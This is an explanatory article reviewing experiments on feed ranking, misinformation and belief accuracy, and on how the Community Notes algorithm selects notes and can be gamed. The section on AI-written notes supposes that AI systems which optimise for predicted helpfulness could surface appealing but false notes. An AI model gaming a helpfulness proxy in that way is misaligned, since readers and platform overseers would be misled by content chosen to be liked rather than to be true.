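Outsiders can seldom test a ranking algorithm reliably, because the company that owns it can change it at any time. Bluesky, a platform similar to X, lets anyone build a feed for its users. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues used this feature for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, published in *Nature*. They recruited 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

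The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as X and Facebook do. The second was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", demoted toxic posts and the accounts that post most, and promoted posts likely to lead to constructive discussion.

According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, engagement ranking had its largest effects on moral outrage and political content. Users of the engagement feed saw about 37% more of these than users of the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. They also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. The third feed consistently showed less outrage and toxicity than the engagement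 feed, and its users reported enjoying Bluesky more after the election.

Because the researchers wrote all three algorithms, the difference between the first two feeds is good evidence of what engagement ranking adds, at least among Bluesky's left-leaning users. But Brady and colleagues measured outrage, toxicity and people's perceptions of social norms, and did not check whether posts were true. People can post angrily about a real scandal or calmly about a fake miracle cure, so these measures don't show how accurate a feed is. Other recent experiments that varied the ranking didn't measure the accuracy of posts either. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied political opinion, and *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, from the University of Copenhagen, tested users' factual judgements.

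### When the ranked feed was more reliable

The best-known experiment that did measure untrustworthy content found less of it in ranked feeds than in chronological ones, the opposite of what critics of engagement ranking expected. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and reported it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* From September 24 to December 23, 2020, they gave a random group of consenting users on each platform a chronological feed and left the others with the usual ranked one. On both platforms, the chronological group spent much less time and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

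Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that Facebook's ranking predicted engagement but also demoted sources that repeatedly shared misinformation, and that a chronological feed removes this penalty along with the rest of the ranking. The penalty can hide the effect of ranking by engagement. As a hypothetical example, if 4% of a chronological feed were unreliable, ranking by predicted engagement alone might raise that to 5%, and a penalty that halved it would leave 2.5%. The ranked feed would then have a smaller unreliable share than the chronological one, even though the engagement part of the formula had increased it. Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's whole system with no ranking at all, so their result cannot show whether the engagement part raised or lowered the unreliable share.

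Researchers also dispute whether Guess and colleagues tested Facebook's usual ranked feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed during the experiment, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Meta called these temporary changes "break-glass" measures and meant them to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The ranked feed in the experiment may therefore have contained less misinformation than the one people normally used.

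Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% between election day and early March 2021. They concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the gap that Guess and colleagues found.

A rough calculation suggests that the emergency measures would not explain all of the difference between the feeds. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, there were about 59 in the same length of ranked feed. If the measures had cut that number by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have contained 59 / 0.76, or about 78, which is still 22% fewer than the chronological feed. The experiment began almost six weeks before election day, which would make the effect of the measures smaller and the remaining gap larger, but a surge of false claims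 after the election may have hidden part of their effect. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts from accounts with at least two reports for misinformation, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news sites.

Nobody outside Meta can settle the matter, because the company has not published the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. Guess and colleagues had declared their methods in advance, but Meta did not have to declare changes to its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could therefore improve its feed while researchers are studying it. They also cite claims by some Facebook employees that the company later withdrew the measures to increase growth.

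An audit of Twitter timelines also favors the ranked feed. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang et al., 2024) found that the algorithmic timeline contained less news than the chronological one, but news of higher quality. A company can go much further if it chooses to. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan et al., 2026) reports on another experiment from the 2020 election, which cut users' exposure to untrustworthy sources in their feeds by about 70% on both platforms. The average user saw relatively little content from such sources, while a small group saw most of it, so a platform-wide average may be a poor measure of the effect on the people most exposed.

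### How a platform's structure changes the effect

Ranking by popularity could even improve a feed without any penalty for unreliable sources. Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026), in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, simulated simplified versions of four platforms, each with about 10,000 artificial users. On the Reddit-like platform, people posted in separate communities. The Twitter-like one had followers, and the Facebook-like one had a mixture of friends, groups and pages. On the TikTok-like platform, every post could go to everyone. The researchers ran each platform once with a chronological feed and once with a feed that put the most reshared posts first, and repeated everything ten times. They scored the quality of posts from −1 to +1 and averaged it over everything the users saw:

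| Simulated platform | Chronological feed | Popularity ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Facebook-like | 0.409 | 0.481 |
| Twitter-like | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| TikTok-like | 0.382 | 0.032 |

On the Facebook-like and Twitter-like platforms, posts became popular by being reshared, and users reshared only posts that met their own standard of quality. Ranking popular posts first therefore raised average quality modestly. On the Reddit-like platform, communities limited what each user could see so tightly that the ranking made no difference.

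On the TikTok-like platform, the first few posts to gain reshares filled everyone's feed and shut out almost everything that came later. The proportion of posts that anyone saw fell from 16.9% to 0.2%. Because posts succeeded by being early, average quality varied between runs, from −0.243 to +0.439, much as the most popular songs varied between identical runs of the MusicLab experiment.

Saeed and colleagues and Germano and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about platforms like Facebook, largely because they make different assumptions about sharing. Saeed and colleagues assume that people share what is good, while Germano and colleagues assume that the people furthest from the truth share most. Mosleh and colleagues found that lower-rated links draw slightly more engagement, which counts against the first assumption, though their finding concerns publishers rather than individual articles.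 Neither model fully covers a modern ranking system. Saeed and colleagues left out personalisation and moderation, and their TikTok-like platform showed everyone the same popular posts, unlike the real TikTok.

### Facebook's retreat from news

A platform can also change how much unreliable news people see by showing them less news of every kind. Meta demoted news and political posts on Facebook from 2021 until January 2025, when it reversed the policy. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) tracked 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025, using data on 5.2 million posts and 7.9 billion reactions. For comparison, they included 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League.

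Reactions to news posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose by the same percentage. The news organisations had not posted less, and Talaga and colleagues found no comparable fall in visits to the organisations' websites. The two sharpest drops came around the time of Meta's announcements. Average reactions per news post fell from 1,793 to 1,185 around April 2022, when Meta was extending the policy to all users, and from 845 to 520 around June 2023, after it had tightened the policy further.

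Over the whole period, low-quality outlets averaged 2,924 reactions per post, against 915 for high-quality ones. This gap is far bigger than the 7% in Mosleh and colleagues' study, but it doesn't isolate the effect of quality because it compares different outlets with different audiences. The gap was widest around the 2016 and 2020 elections. It largely closed while Meta was demoting news, when low-quality outlets lost the most reactions and all the outlets fell to similarly low levels.

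A user's feed in 2023 therefore probably contained less unreliable news than in 2020, but also less reliable news. The policy was a success if judged by the number of falsehoods on display, but a failure if judged by how much accurate news reached people.

When Meta ended the policy, average reactions per post almost doubled, from 633 to 1,193. Only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. Meta loosened its moderation at the same time, and President Trump's second term began that month, so Talaga and colleagues could not tell whether these outlets gained because of the new ranking or because of the news itself. They counted reactions, not views, and their data end on February 13, 2025, about five weeks after the reversal.

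## What engagement ranking does to what people believe

A less accurate feed does not necessarily make its users' beliefs less accurate. Few researchers have tested whether ranking changes beliefs, and their results differ. One laboratory experiment suggested that the choice of ranking affects how accurate people's beliefs are, but in a much larger experiment on Facebook and Instagram, researchers removed most untrustworthy content and found no change in beliefs.

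### One set of posts, five rankings

For *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) built a miniature feed and controlled every post in it. A later version (Burton and colleagues, 2026) appeared at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and reached the same main conclusions.

In spring 2023, 500 American residents recruited online, half of them liberal and half conservative, judged 72 short posts paraphrased from real ones. The posts covered six topics, with 12 on each, half arguing for a claim and half against. Participants could upvote a post, downvote it, or pass if they felt unsure or indifferent. They were more likely to upvote a post that agreed with their opinion (57%) than one that did not (24%). Toxic posts drew more votes overall.

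In June, about 1,000 other people rated their belief in each claim from 0 to 100, saw three of the 12 posts about it, and then rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five rankings, which determined the three posts:

- Random ranking drew the posts by chance.
- Plain engagement ranking chose the posts with the most votes, counting everyone's upvotes and downvotes together.
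- Personalised engagement ranking chose the posts with the most upvotes from the user's own political side. Burton and colleagues designed it to mimic today's platforms.
- Bridging-based ranking chose the posts whose upvotes were most evenly balanced between liberals and conservatives.
- Intelligence-based ranking chose the posts with the largest sum of upvotes from the other political side and passes from the user's own side.

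Intelligence-based ranking is meant to promote content that will make a group's judgements more accurate, even when nobody yet knows the right answer. A post that opponents like and allies pass over may contain an inconvenient fact the allies have neglected, but the ranking does not check whether the post is true.

One of the claims was that President Biden's approval rating would be above 44% at the end of July. Suppose 250 liberals and 250 conservatives had voted as follows on four invented posts about it:

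| Invented post | Liberals: up / down / pass | Conservatives: up / down / pass | Comes first for a liberal user under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises Biden's record | 180 / 20 / 50 | 30 / 100 / 120 | Personalised engagement |
| Insults Biden's supporters | 20 / 210 / 20 | 150 / 60 / 40 | Plain engagement |
| Cites a run of poor polls | 40 / 60 / 150 | 160 / 20 / 70 | Intelligence-based |
| Says ratings rarely move in summer | 90 / 40 / 120 | 85 / 45 / 120 | Bridging-based |

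The insulting post wins under plain engagement because it has 440 votes, nearly half of them downvotes from liberals. The post about polls wins under the intelligence-based rule with 160 conservative upvotes and 150 liberal passes.

### Which rankings made beliefs more accurate

Three of the six claims were forecasts. The one about Biden turned out false. The other two were about whether the S&P 500 share index would close lower on July 31 than on January 31 (it did not) and whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record (it was). The experiment finished a month before the answers were known, so neither participants nor researchers could look them up.

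Burton and colleagues scored beliefs by their squared distance from the outcome, which is the Brier score on a scale of 0 to 100. They calculated both the average individual error and the error of the group's average belief. The average individual error can fall just because people's beliefs move closer together. Suppose two people give an event chances of 40% and 80%, and it happens. Their individual errors are 3,600 and 400, which average 2,000, while their average belief of 60% has an error of 40² = 1,600. If both moved to 60%, the average individual error would fall to 1,600, but the group's forecast would not change.

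To compare rankings, the researchers drew 10,000 groups of 100 people from each condition. They then worked out how often a group under one ranking improved more than a group under another, which they call the probability of superiority. A figure of 50% means no difference. For intelligence-based ranking, averaged over the three forecasts, the results were:

| Intelligence-based ranking against | Collective accuracy | Individual accuracy |
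|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 80% |
| Personalised engagement | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging-based | 57% | 59% |
| Plain engagement | 17% | 25% |

Intelligence-based ranking did better than three of the alternatives, but plain engagement ranking beat it about 83% of the time on collective accuracy and 75% of the time on individual accuracy. Personalised engagement ranking did worse than every other ranking on both measures.

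Participants' opinions of the posts were a poor guide to these results. The personalised engagement feed left people least accurate, but they rated their posts as more insightful than any other group did, and gave them the most upvotes and fewest downvotes. A company that chose a feed by asking users how informative it was would therefore have chosen this one. People with the plain engagement feed rated their posts as the least civil and most emotional, and as less insightful than people with the bridging-based or intelligence-based feeds rated theirs.

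On the three matters of opinion (content moderation, gender-neutral bathrooms and religion), the researchers measured only whether beliefs moved closer together. Bridging-based ranking is meant to do this, and it beat personalised engagement 65% of the time. But it beat random posts only 35% of the time, and also did worse than plain engagement and intelligence-based ranking.

These percentages are less certain than 10,000 groups might suggest. Each condition had only about 200 people, so the groups of 100 overlap heavily, and redrawing them cannot show what a different 200 people would have done. Burton and colleagues avoided standard significance tests because drawing more groups would have made any difference look significant. They set a low bar for calling a hypothesis partly supported, requiring a figure above 51% against at least one other ranking.

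A rough calculation gives a stricter standard. If two rankings had identical effects, and chance differences between the people in each condition on one forecast were unrelated to those on another, the three-forecast average would still fall between about 18% and 82% in 19 out of 20 experiments. Only the 17% for collective accuracy against plain engagement is outside that range, and only slightly. The clearest result in the table therefore went against the researchers' hypothesis, and the poor result for personalised engagement is suggestive at best.

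### What the experiment says about "engagement"

According to the University of Copenhagen's summary of the research, intelligence-based ranking improved factual judgements compared with engagement-based ranking. In the 2024 results, it did better than personalised engagement ranking but worse than the non-personalised kind. Anyone who claims that engagement ranking misleads people therefore needs to specify whose engagement counts and whether hostile reactions count.

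Burton and colleagues do not explain why plain engagement did so well. Counting downvotes may have helped, because it showed people contested posts that their own side disliked. Personalised engagement showed them only what their side had approved, and people mostly approve of what they already believe. Commercial feeds fall between the two. X's formula rewards replies, including angry ones, but it also personalises its forecasts and deducts points for "not interested".

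Forecasts are a good test in that researchers can't choose the right answers to suit themselves, but three are too few to reveal much about accuracy in general. Someone can reason well and still be wrong about a share index. Two of the three claims also turned out false, so a feed that merely made people more doubtful would have scored well. If everyone moved from 50 to 45 on all three, the squared error would fall from 2,500 to 2,025 on each false claim and rise to 3,025 on the true one, a net improvement without any new knowledge. Forecasts also differ from beliefs about things that have already happened, which are the subject of most misinformation.

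The effects also varied considerably by topic. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* notes that neither alternative ranking was better in every situation, and quotes Lorenz-Spreen as saying the team deliberately tested highly simplified algorithms.

### Removing untrustworthy sources from real feeds

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues tested whether beliefs changed in the 2020 election experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources on real platforms by about 70%. They found no measurable effect on any outcome they had declared in advance, even among people who had previously seen a lot of content from these sources.

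According to a critique of the study by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney, nearly 16,000 volunteers took part, and for three months the researchers removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of them. On each platform they measured ten outcomes, including whether people believed false claims, how well they could tell these from true ones, how polarised they were and how much they trusted the media.

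The median user saw little content from untrustworthy sources, which supplied 1.1% of what they saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. But about 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of the content from these sources. For the most exposed 2.5%, the sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

If the removal had improved some measure of accuracy by 4 points among the most exposed 2.5% of users and had no effect on anyone else, the average would have risen by only 0.1 points. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues looked at heavily exposed users separately, but Rizoiu notes that the estimates for them are less precise. These users may also be the hardest to influence through a feed. In a review of research on misinformation, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues found that exposure is concentrated among a narrow fringe with strong motivations to seek out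 such content. They may already hold the beliefs, and can look elsewhere if Facebook stops supplying the material.

Rizoiu raises several other limits:

- A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice. They published about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020, and although software then matched their verdicts to far more posts, sources they missed counted as trustworthy.
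- Meta's emergency election measures were in force for part of the experiment, so the comparison group's feeds were cleaner than usual.
- The treatment removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, for three months, whereas political attitudes form over decades.
- People who volunteer for such a study may not resemble other users.

Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, though the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text. The result may also not apply today, because Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and the authors say that exposure to falsehoods could rise considerably without it.

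Even with these limits, a randomised study of this size is good evidence that removing known repeat offenders for a few months does not make the average user's beliefs noticeably more accurate. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a field test of alternative feeds, also found no effect on news knowledge. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) tracked the online activity of two large groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. However, that study was observational and measured platform use rather than the effect of ranking.

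### Misleading posts that source lists miss

A list of untrustworthy sources leaves out misleading stories from reputable ones, and these can do more damage. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes research in which Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated this difference for stories about COVID-19 vaccines. They defined a post's impact as its persuasive effect multiplied by the number of people who saw it.

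To measure persuasion, researchers showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. The researchers used this relationship to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated widely on Facebook in early 2021, and combined the predictions with Facebook's data on views.

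Facebook links that fact-checkers flagged as misinformation were more persuasive than unflagged links when people saw them, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. Links to websites with low credibility ratings received 5.1%. According to CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, the flagged links lowered intentions to vaccinate by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

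The figure for flagged links is small because they had only 8.7 million views among some 233 million American users, or about one view for every 27 people. Seeing false claims about the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 points, and dividing that by 27 gives roughly 0.06 points.

The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* article headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who scroll past a headline never open the story. The removal that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues tested would probably have left a post like this in place because it came from a mainstream newspaper. A feed that ranked by source quality might have promoted it.

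The 46-fold ratio is estimated from predictions, and nobody observed whether the people who saw these links decided against a vaccine. Multiplying persuasion by views also assumes that a tenth alarming headline is as persuasive as the first, which could exaggerate the effect of heavily viewed stories. The study also measured intentions rather than beliefs, and someone might read an accurate report of a rare side effect and become less willing to get vaccinated without believing anything false. Still, the study shows that lists of bad sources can miss most of the content that changes minds.

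### Switching an algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on a feed algorithm changed real users' opinions, but they found no such effect from switching it off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological one and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could compare users who had the algorithm switched on, switched off, or left as it was.

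Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed moved political opinions in a conservative direction. People who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. A combined index of their opinions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change.

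Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. This half of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the other half, so a shortage of participants does not explain the result.

Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation based on the accounts that people follow. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users began following those accounts, whose posts would then appear even in a chronological feed. In that feed, users who had been switched to the algorithm would have seen about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than users who had stayed on the chronological setting. When someone who has used the algorithm for years switches it off, they still follow the accounts they chose to follow while using it.

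The asymmetry may also have arisen because the two groups were different kinds of people. Users had to opt out of X's algorithm to get the chronological feed, and those who had done so were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not adjust for personality traits such as a desire for control.

None of these outcomes measures accuracy. A user who comes to care more about immigration, or to think less of Zelensky, has not necessarily acquired a false belief. The algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did. That could leave people less well informed, but the researchers did not test users' knowledge.

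### Why the results differ

The asymmetry on X may explain why Guess and colleagues found no measurable change in political attitudes when they gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Their earlier experiment also switched an algorithm off, and participants kept the accounts they had already followed. This explanation fits Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' result less well because their experiment removed the posts themselves, though participants could still have kept beliefs they had formed earlier.

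The amount of relevant material also differed greatly. Burton and colleagues' participants saw three posts about a single question, had to vote on or pass each one, and gave their answer immediately. Few people have firm views on where a share index will close, so three arguments could easily change their answers. The researchers did not check whether the change lasted a week. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed material on assorted subjects, around 1% of a feed, and asked about politics, on which many people had already made up their minds.

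If the amount of reliable and unreliable content people see affects their beliefs, adding reliable content may improve accuracy more than removing unreliable content. A user who sees almost no misinformation gains little from its removal but may still learn a lot from a newspaper. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* reports an experiment that gave social media users incentives to follow news accounts, and their beliefs became more accurate.

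Experiments that change the feeds of a few thousand people also miss any effect that works through the people who write the posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that these people learn from ranking which messages spread, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. If outrage earns a politician more views, the politician may post more of it, and people with a chronological feed will see it too. Both groups in a randomised experiment would then see posts from the same altered supply, so comparing them would not reveal the change. Clementson's argument is not a measurement of this effect. Testing it would require changing the ranking for whole communities, including the people who post, for long enough that they adapt.

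## Building a feed that rewards accuracy

Most feeds score posts with a formula that has no term for accuracy, but a designer can add one. The term needs a signal, which is a number that tends to be higher for accurate posts than for false ones, and a weight, which sets how much the signal counts relative to predicted engagement. Ideally the signal would cover most posts, be available within minutes and be hard to manipulate, but no signal tried so far does all three.

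### How Community Notes selects a note

The best-tested signal comes from Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Users who join as contributors write short corrections to posts, called notes, and rate each other's notes as helpful or unhelpful. An algorithm decides which notes everyone sees based on these ratings. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version.

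Imagine a table with a row for every contributor and a column for every note. It has a 1 for each helpful rating, a 0 for each unhelpful one, and a blank wherever a contributor has not rated a note. The algorithm looks for a small set of numbers that reproduces the ratings as closely as possible, a technique called matrix factorisation:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- r is the predicted rating of note n by user u.
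- μ is contributors' general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- i_u is how much more generous this user is than the average contributor.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the user and the note, as positions on a scale with zero in the middle. Their product raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.
- i_n, the note's intercept, is the helpfulness that the other terms cannot explain.

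In 2022 Twitter displayed a note if its helpfulness score, adjusted for the viewpoints of the people who rated it, was at least 0.40. The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics. It assigns two users similar viewpoint scores if they have tended to rate the same notes in the same way.

The algorithm chooses the numbers that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty on the intercepts is five times the penalty on the viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03), so where either could explain a rating, most of the credit goes to viewpoint. Suppose contributors belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone. Three invented notes would then come out roughly as follows:

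| Ratings | Overall approval | Viewpoint f_n | Intercept i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of each camp approves | 80% | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 80 people in one camp all approve, 20 in the other all reject | 80% | 0.50 | 0.20 | No |
| 100 people in one camp all approve, nobody in the other rates | 100% | 0.58 | 0.12 | No |

Both camps rated the first note alike, so its viewpoint term, f_n, is zero and its intercept, i_n, is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. For the second note, i_n + f_n must equal 0.7 to match the first camp's ratings, and i_n − f_n must equal −0.3 to match the second's, so i_n is 0.2. For the third, any two numbers that add up to 0.7 would fit the ratings, and the penalty is smallest when f_n is five times i_n. Birdwatch's earlier rule, which published any note with at least 84% approval, would have published only the third note.

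The algorithm runs twice. After the first run, it drops contributors whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with those who have written too many unhelpful notes. In the original data, this removed about half of the raters. The filter keeps out careless and hostile raters, but it also gives contributors a reason to match their ratings to the consensus they expect.

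Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, also tested whether notes change beliefs. In April 2022 they surveyed Twitter users, showing some people misleading posts alone and others the same posts with notes. Notes the algorithm selected made people about 26% less likely to agree with a post's main claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But when they asked people whether the post was "accurate", notes made no significant difference. They suspect that some people accept that the claim is wrong but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth. Anyone testing a feed's effect on beliefs should therefore ask about specific claims.

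### Accuracy, speed and coverage

A study of the Community Notes that readers see about COVID-19 and vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme for X, cite this study in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). They also cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and other research in which a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

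However, most misleading posts never get a visible note, and the rest often get one late. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, collected figures on X's programme in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026). Between January 2021 and January 2025, only 8.3% of proposed notes reached the public, after an average delay of 26 hours. A different analysis put the average at 65.7 hours after the original post. In a study of misleading posts for which contributors had proposed accurate notes, users never saw those notes on 74% of the posts.

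Delay matters because posts spread early. If a false post gets 80% of its reposts before the note arrives, and the note then cuts further reposts by 46%, the note prevents only about 9% of the total. Because coverage is also low, a feed can use notes to demote posts, but not to promote posts without them.

### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began to let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, which human contributors then rate as usual. Over the following year the total number of human-written and AI-written notes rated helpful each day rose by 86%. By June 2026 a single system, X's own Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes X displayed. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. Among posts with a note rated helpful, 42% had only AI-written ones and 30% only human-written ones, so the AI systems and the volunteers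 partly cover different posts.

X limits how many notes each AI writer can submit, based on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − unhelpful) / (helpful + unhelpful + undecided)

A writer whose last 200 notes included 40 helpful and 10 unhelpful ones has a hit rate of 15%, which is the helpful share minus the unhelpful share. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, a hit rate of 1.4%, so an AI system has to do much better than the typical volunteer to write notes at scale.

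An outside test also favoured AI. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares 1,614 notes that an AI system published on X between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 notes that human contributors wrote on the same posts. Among people who rated all the notes on a given post, the AI notes scored significantly higher for helpfulness. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines a hybrid form on X, in which a language model drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the model revises it until the note settles as helpful or two weeks have passed.

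All of these results measure helpfulness, a proxy for accuracy, and AI writers can optimise for it much harder than volunteers can. The Community Writer drafts up to three notes with each of its two language models and keeps the one that another model predicts people will like. It later deletes notes with poor ratings. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes Supernotes, an experimental system that tests its drafts on a simulated jury of raters with different views. Contributors rated the winning drafts more helpful than the best human-written notes.

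Goodhart's law predicts trouble here. If some false notes sound neutral and well sourced to people on both sides, a system that drafts many notes and keeps the most appealing will find them. X's entry test for new AI writers would not catch this, because it checks that links work, that notes are not abusive, and that enough of them resemble notes people have found helpful, but not whether the notes are true. The 97% accuracy figure comes from notes written before X admitted AI writers, so it doesn't show whether AI notes are accurate. To find that out, fact-checkers would have to audit a sample of them.

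### Gaming and false consensus

Because a note needs approval from both camps, either camp can block it. If one camp's approval of the first note in the table fell from 80% to 50%, the intercept would drop from 0.50 to 0.35 and the note would no longer be shown.

The Columbia Journalism Review described a case in which coordinated ratings may have removed an accurate note. An account called Shadow of Ezra claimed, without credible evidence, that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. A note refuting the claim reached helpful status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost that status about a day later. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another, but could not see who had followed the instructions.

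Platforms try to make this harder by restricting who can rate. On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, contributors have to submit 10 ratings before their ratings count, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. That would stop a subscriber who joined only to vote down one note, but not a group willing to rate other notes first.

The algorithm can also publish a false note if both camps believe it. It divides contributors along whichever line best explains their ratings, which may not be the division that matters most in their country. An expert told the Oversight Board that contributors in a country split between liberals and conservatives might rate notes mainly according to whether they support a particular football star. The algorithm would then require agreement between fans and non-fans. If contributors come mostly from an ethnic majority, a false note about a minority could win approval from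 both halves of the majority. The Board warned of this danger in societies that a single division does not describe well.

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States and introduce its own version of Community Notes, based on X's open-source algorithm. The Oversight Board did not rule on that decision. Meta had asked only which countries to leave out if it extended notes abroad, and the Board had too little data to evaluate the American programme. It did conclude that delays, the small number of published notes and their dependence on reliable outside sources "raise serious doubts" about how far notes can address harmful misinformation. It advised against introducing notes in countries at war or in crisis, and against starting in places with repressive governments or a history of organised disinformation. Meta said in its *Community Notes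 PAO*, updated in June 2026, that it was implementing the recommendation in part.

Meta's switch from fact-checks to notes in the United States also affected ranking. When a fact-checker rated a post false, Meta could show it to fewer people, but a note has no effect on a post's distribution. Notes also rely on fact-checkers, who are among the sources that published notes on X cite most often. If platforms stop paying for fact-checks, contributors will have fewer to cite.

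### Asking users

Users could supply a signal much faster if the platform asked them. One proposal is to put a "Trust" button beside the "Like" button, so that people can reward posts they consider reliable. In simulations of Facebook, participants gave more trusts to accurate posts than to inaccurate ones, and their politics influenced their trusts less than their likes. Participants who received trusts for sharing accurate posts later shared more of them, even dull ones, and fewer false ones. The effect was stronger after feedback on 80 posts than on 16.

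This could improve what people post as well as how posts are ranked. But no major platform has adopted the button, and the experiments gave trusts for accuracy, which made the lesson unusually clear. On a real platform, people would also receive trusts for falsehoods that their followers find believable, and campaigners could organise trusts as easily as they organise ratings of notes. A platform could reduce the partisan part of the problem by counting only trusts from people who usually disagree. Intelligence-based ranking, which looks for posts that opponents approve and allies pass over, also gets more information out of simple votes.

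A platform can also ask people directly whether they want to see more posts like a given one. In February 2023, researchers asked 806 American Twitter users this about the first ten posts from each user's engagement-based feed and the first ten from their chronological feed. Users rated posts in the engagement-based feed slightly higher overall but rated its political posts lower, so Twitter's algorithm was choosing political posts that users said they did not especially want. Of the political posts in the engagement-based feed, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed.

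The researchers then re-ranked each person's posts by the answers. The new feed had less anger and less hostility between parties, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents did not fall. Ranking the less hostile post higher when two were equally wanted fixed much of this, and people wanted the resulting feed just as much.

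The study did not check whether posts were true. Burton and colleagues' experiment suggested that the feed people find most insightful can leave them with the least accurate beliefs. Asking users gives a platform a more considered measure of their approval than clicks do, but it does not measure accuracy.

### Scoring posts by machine

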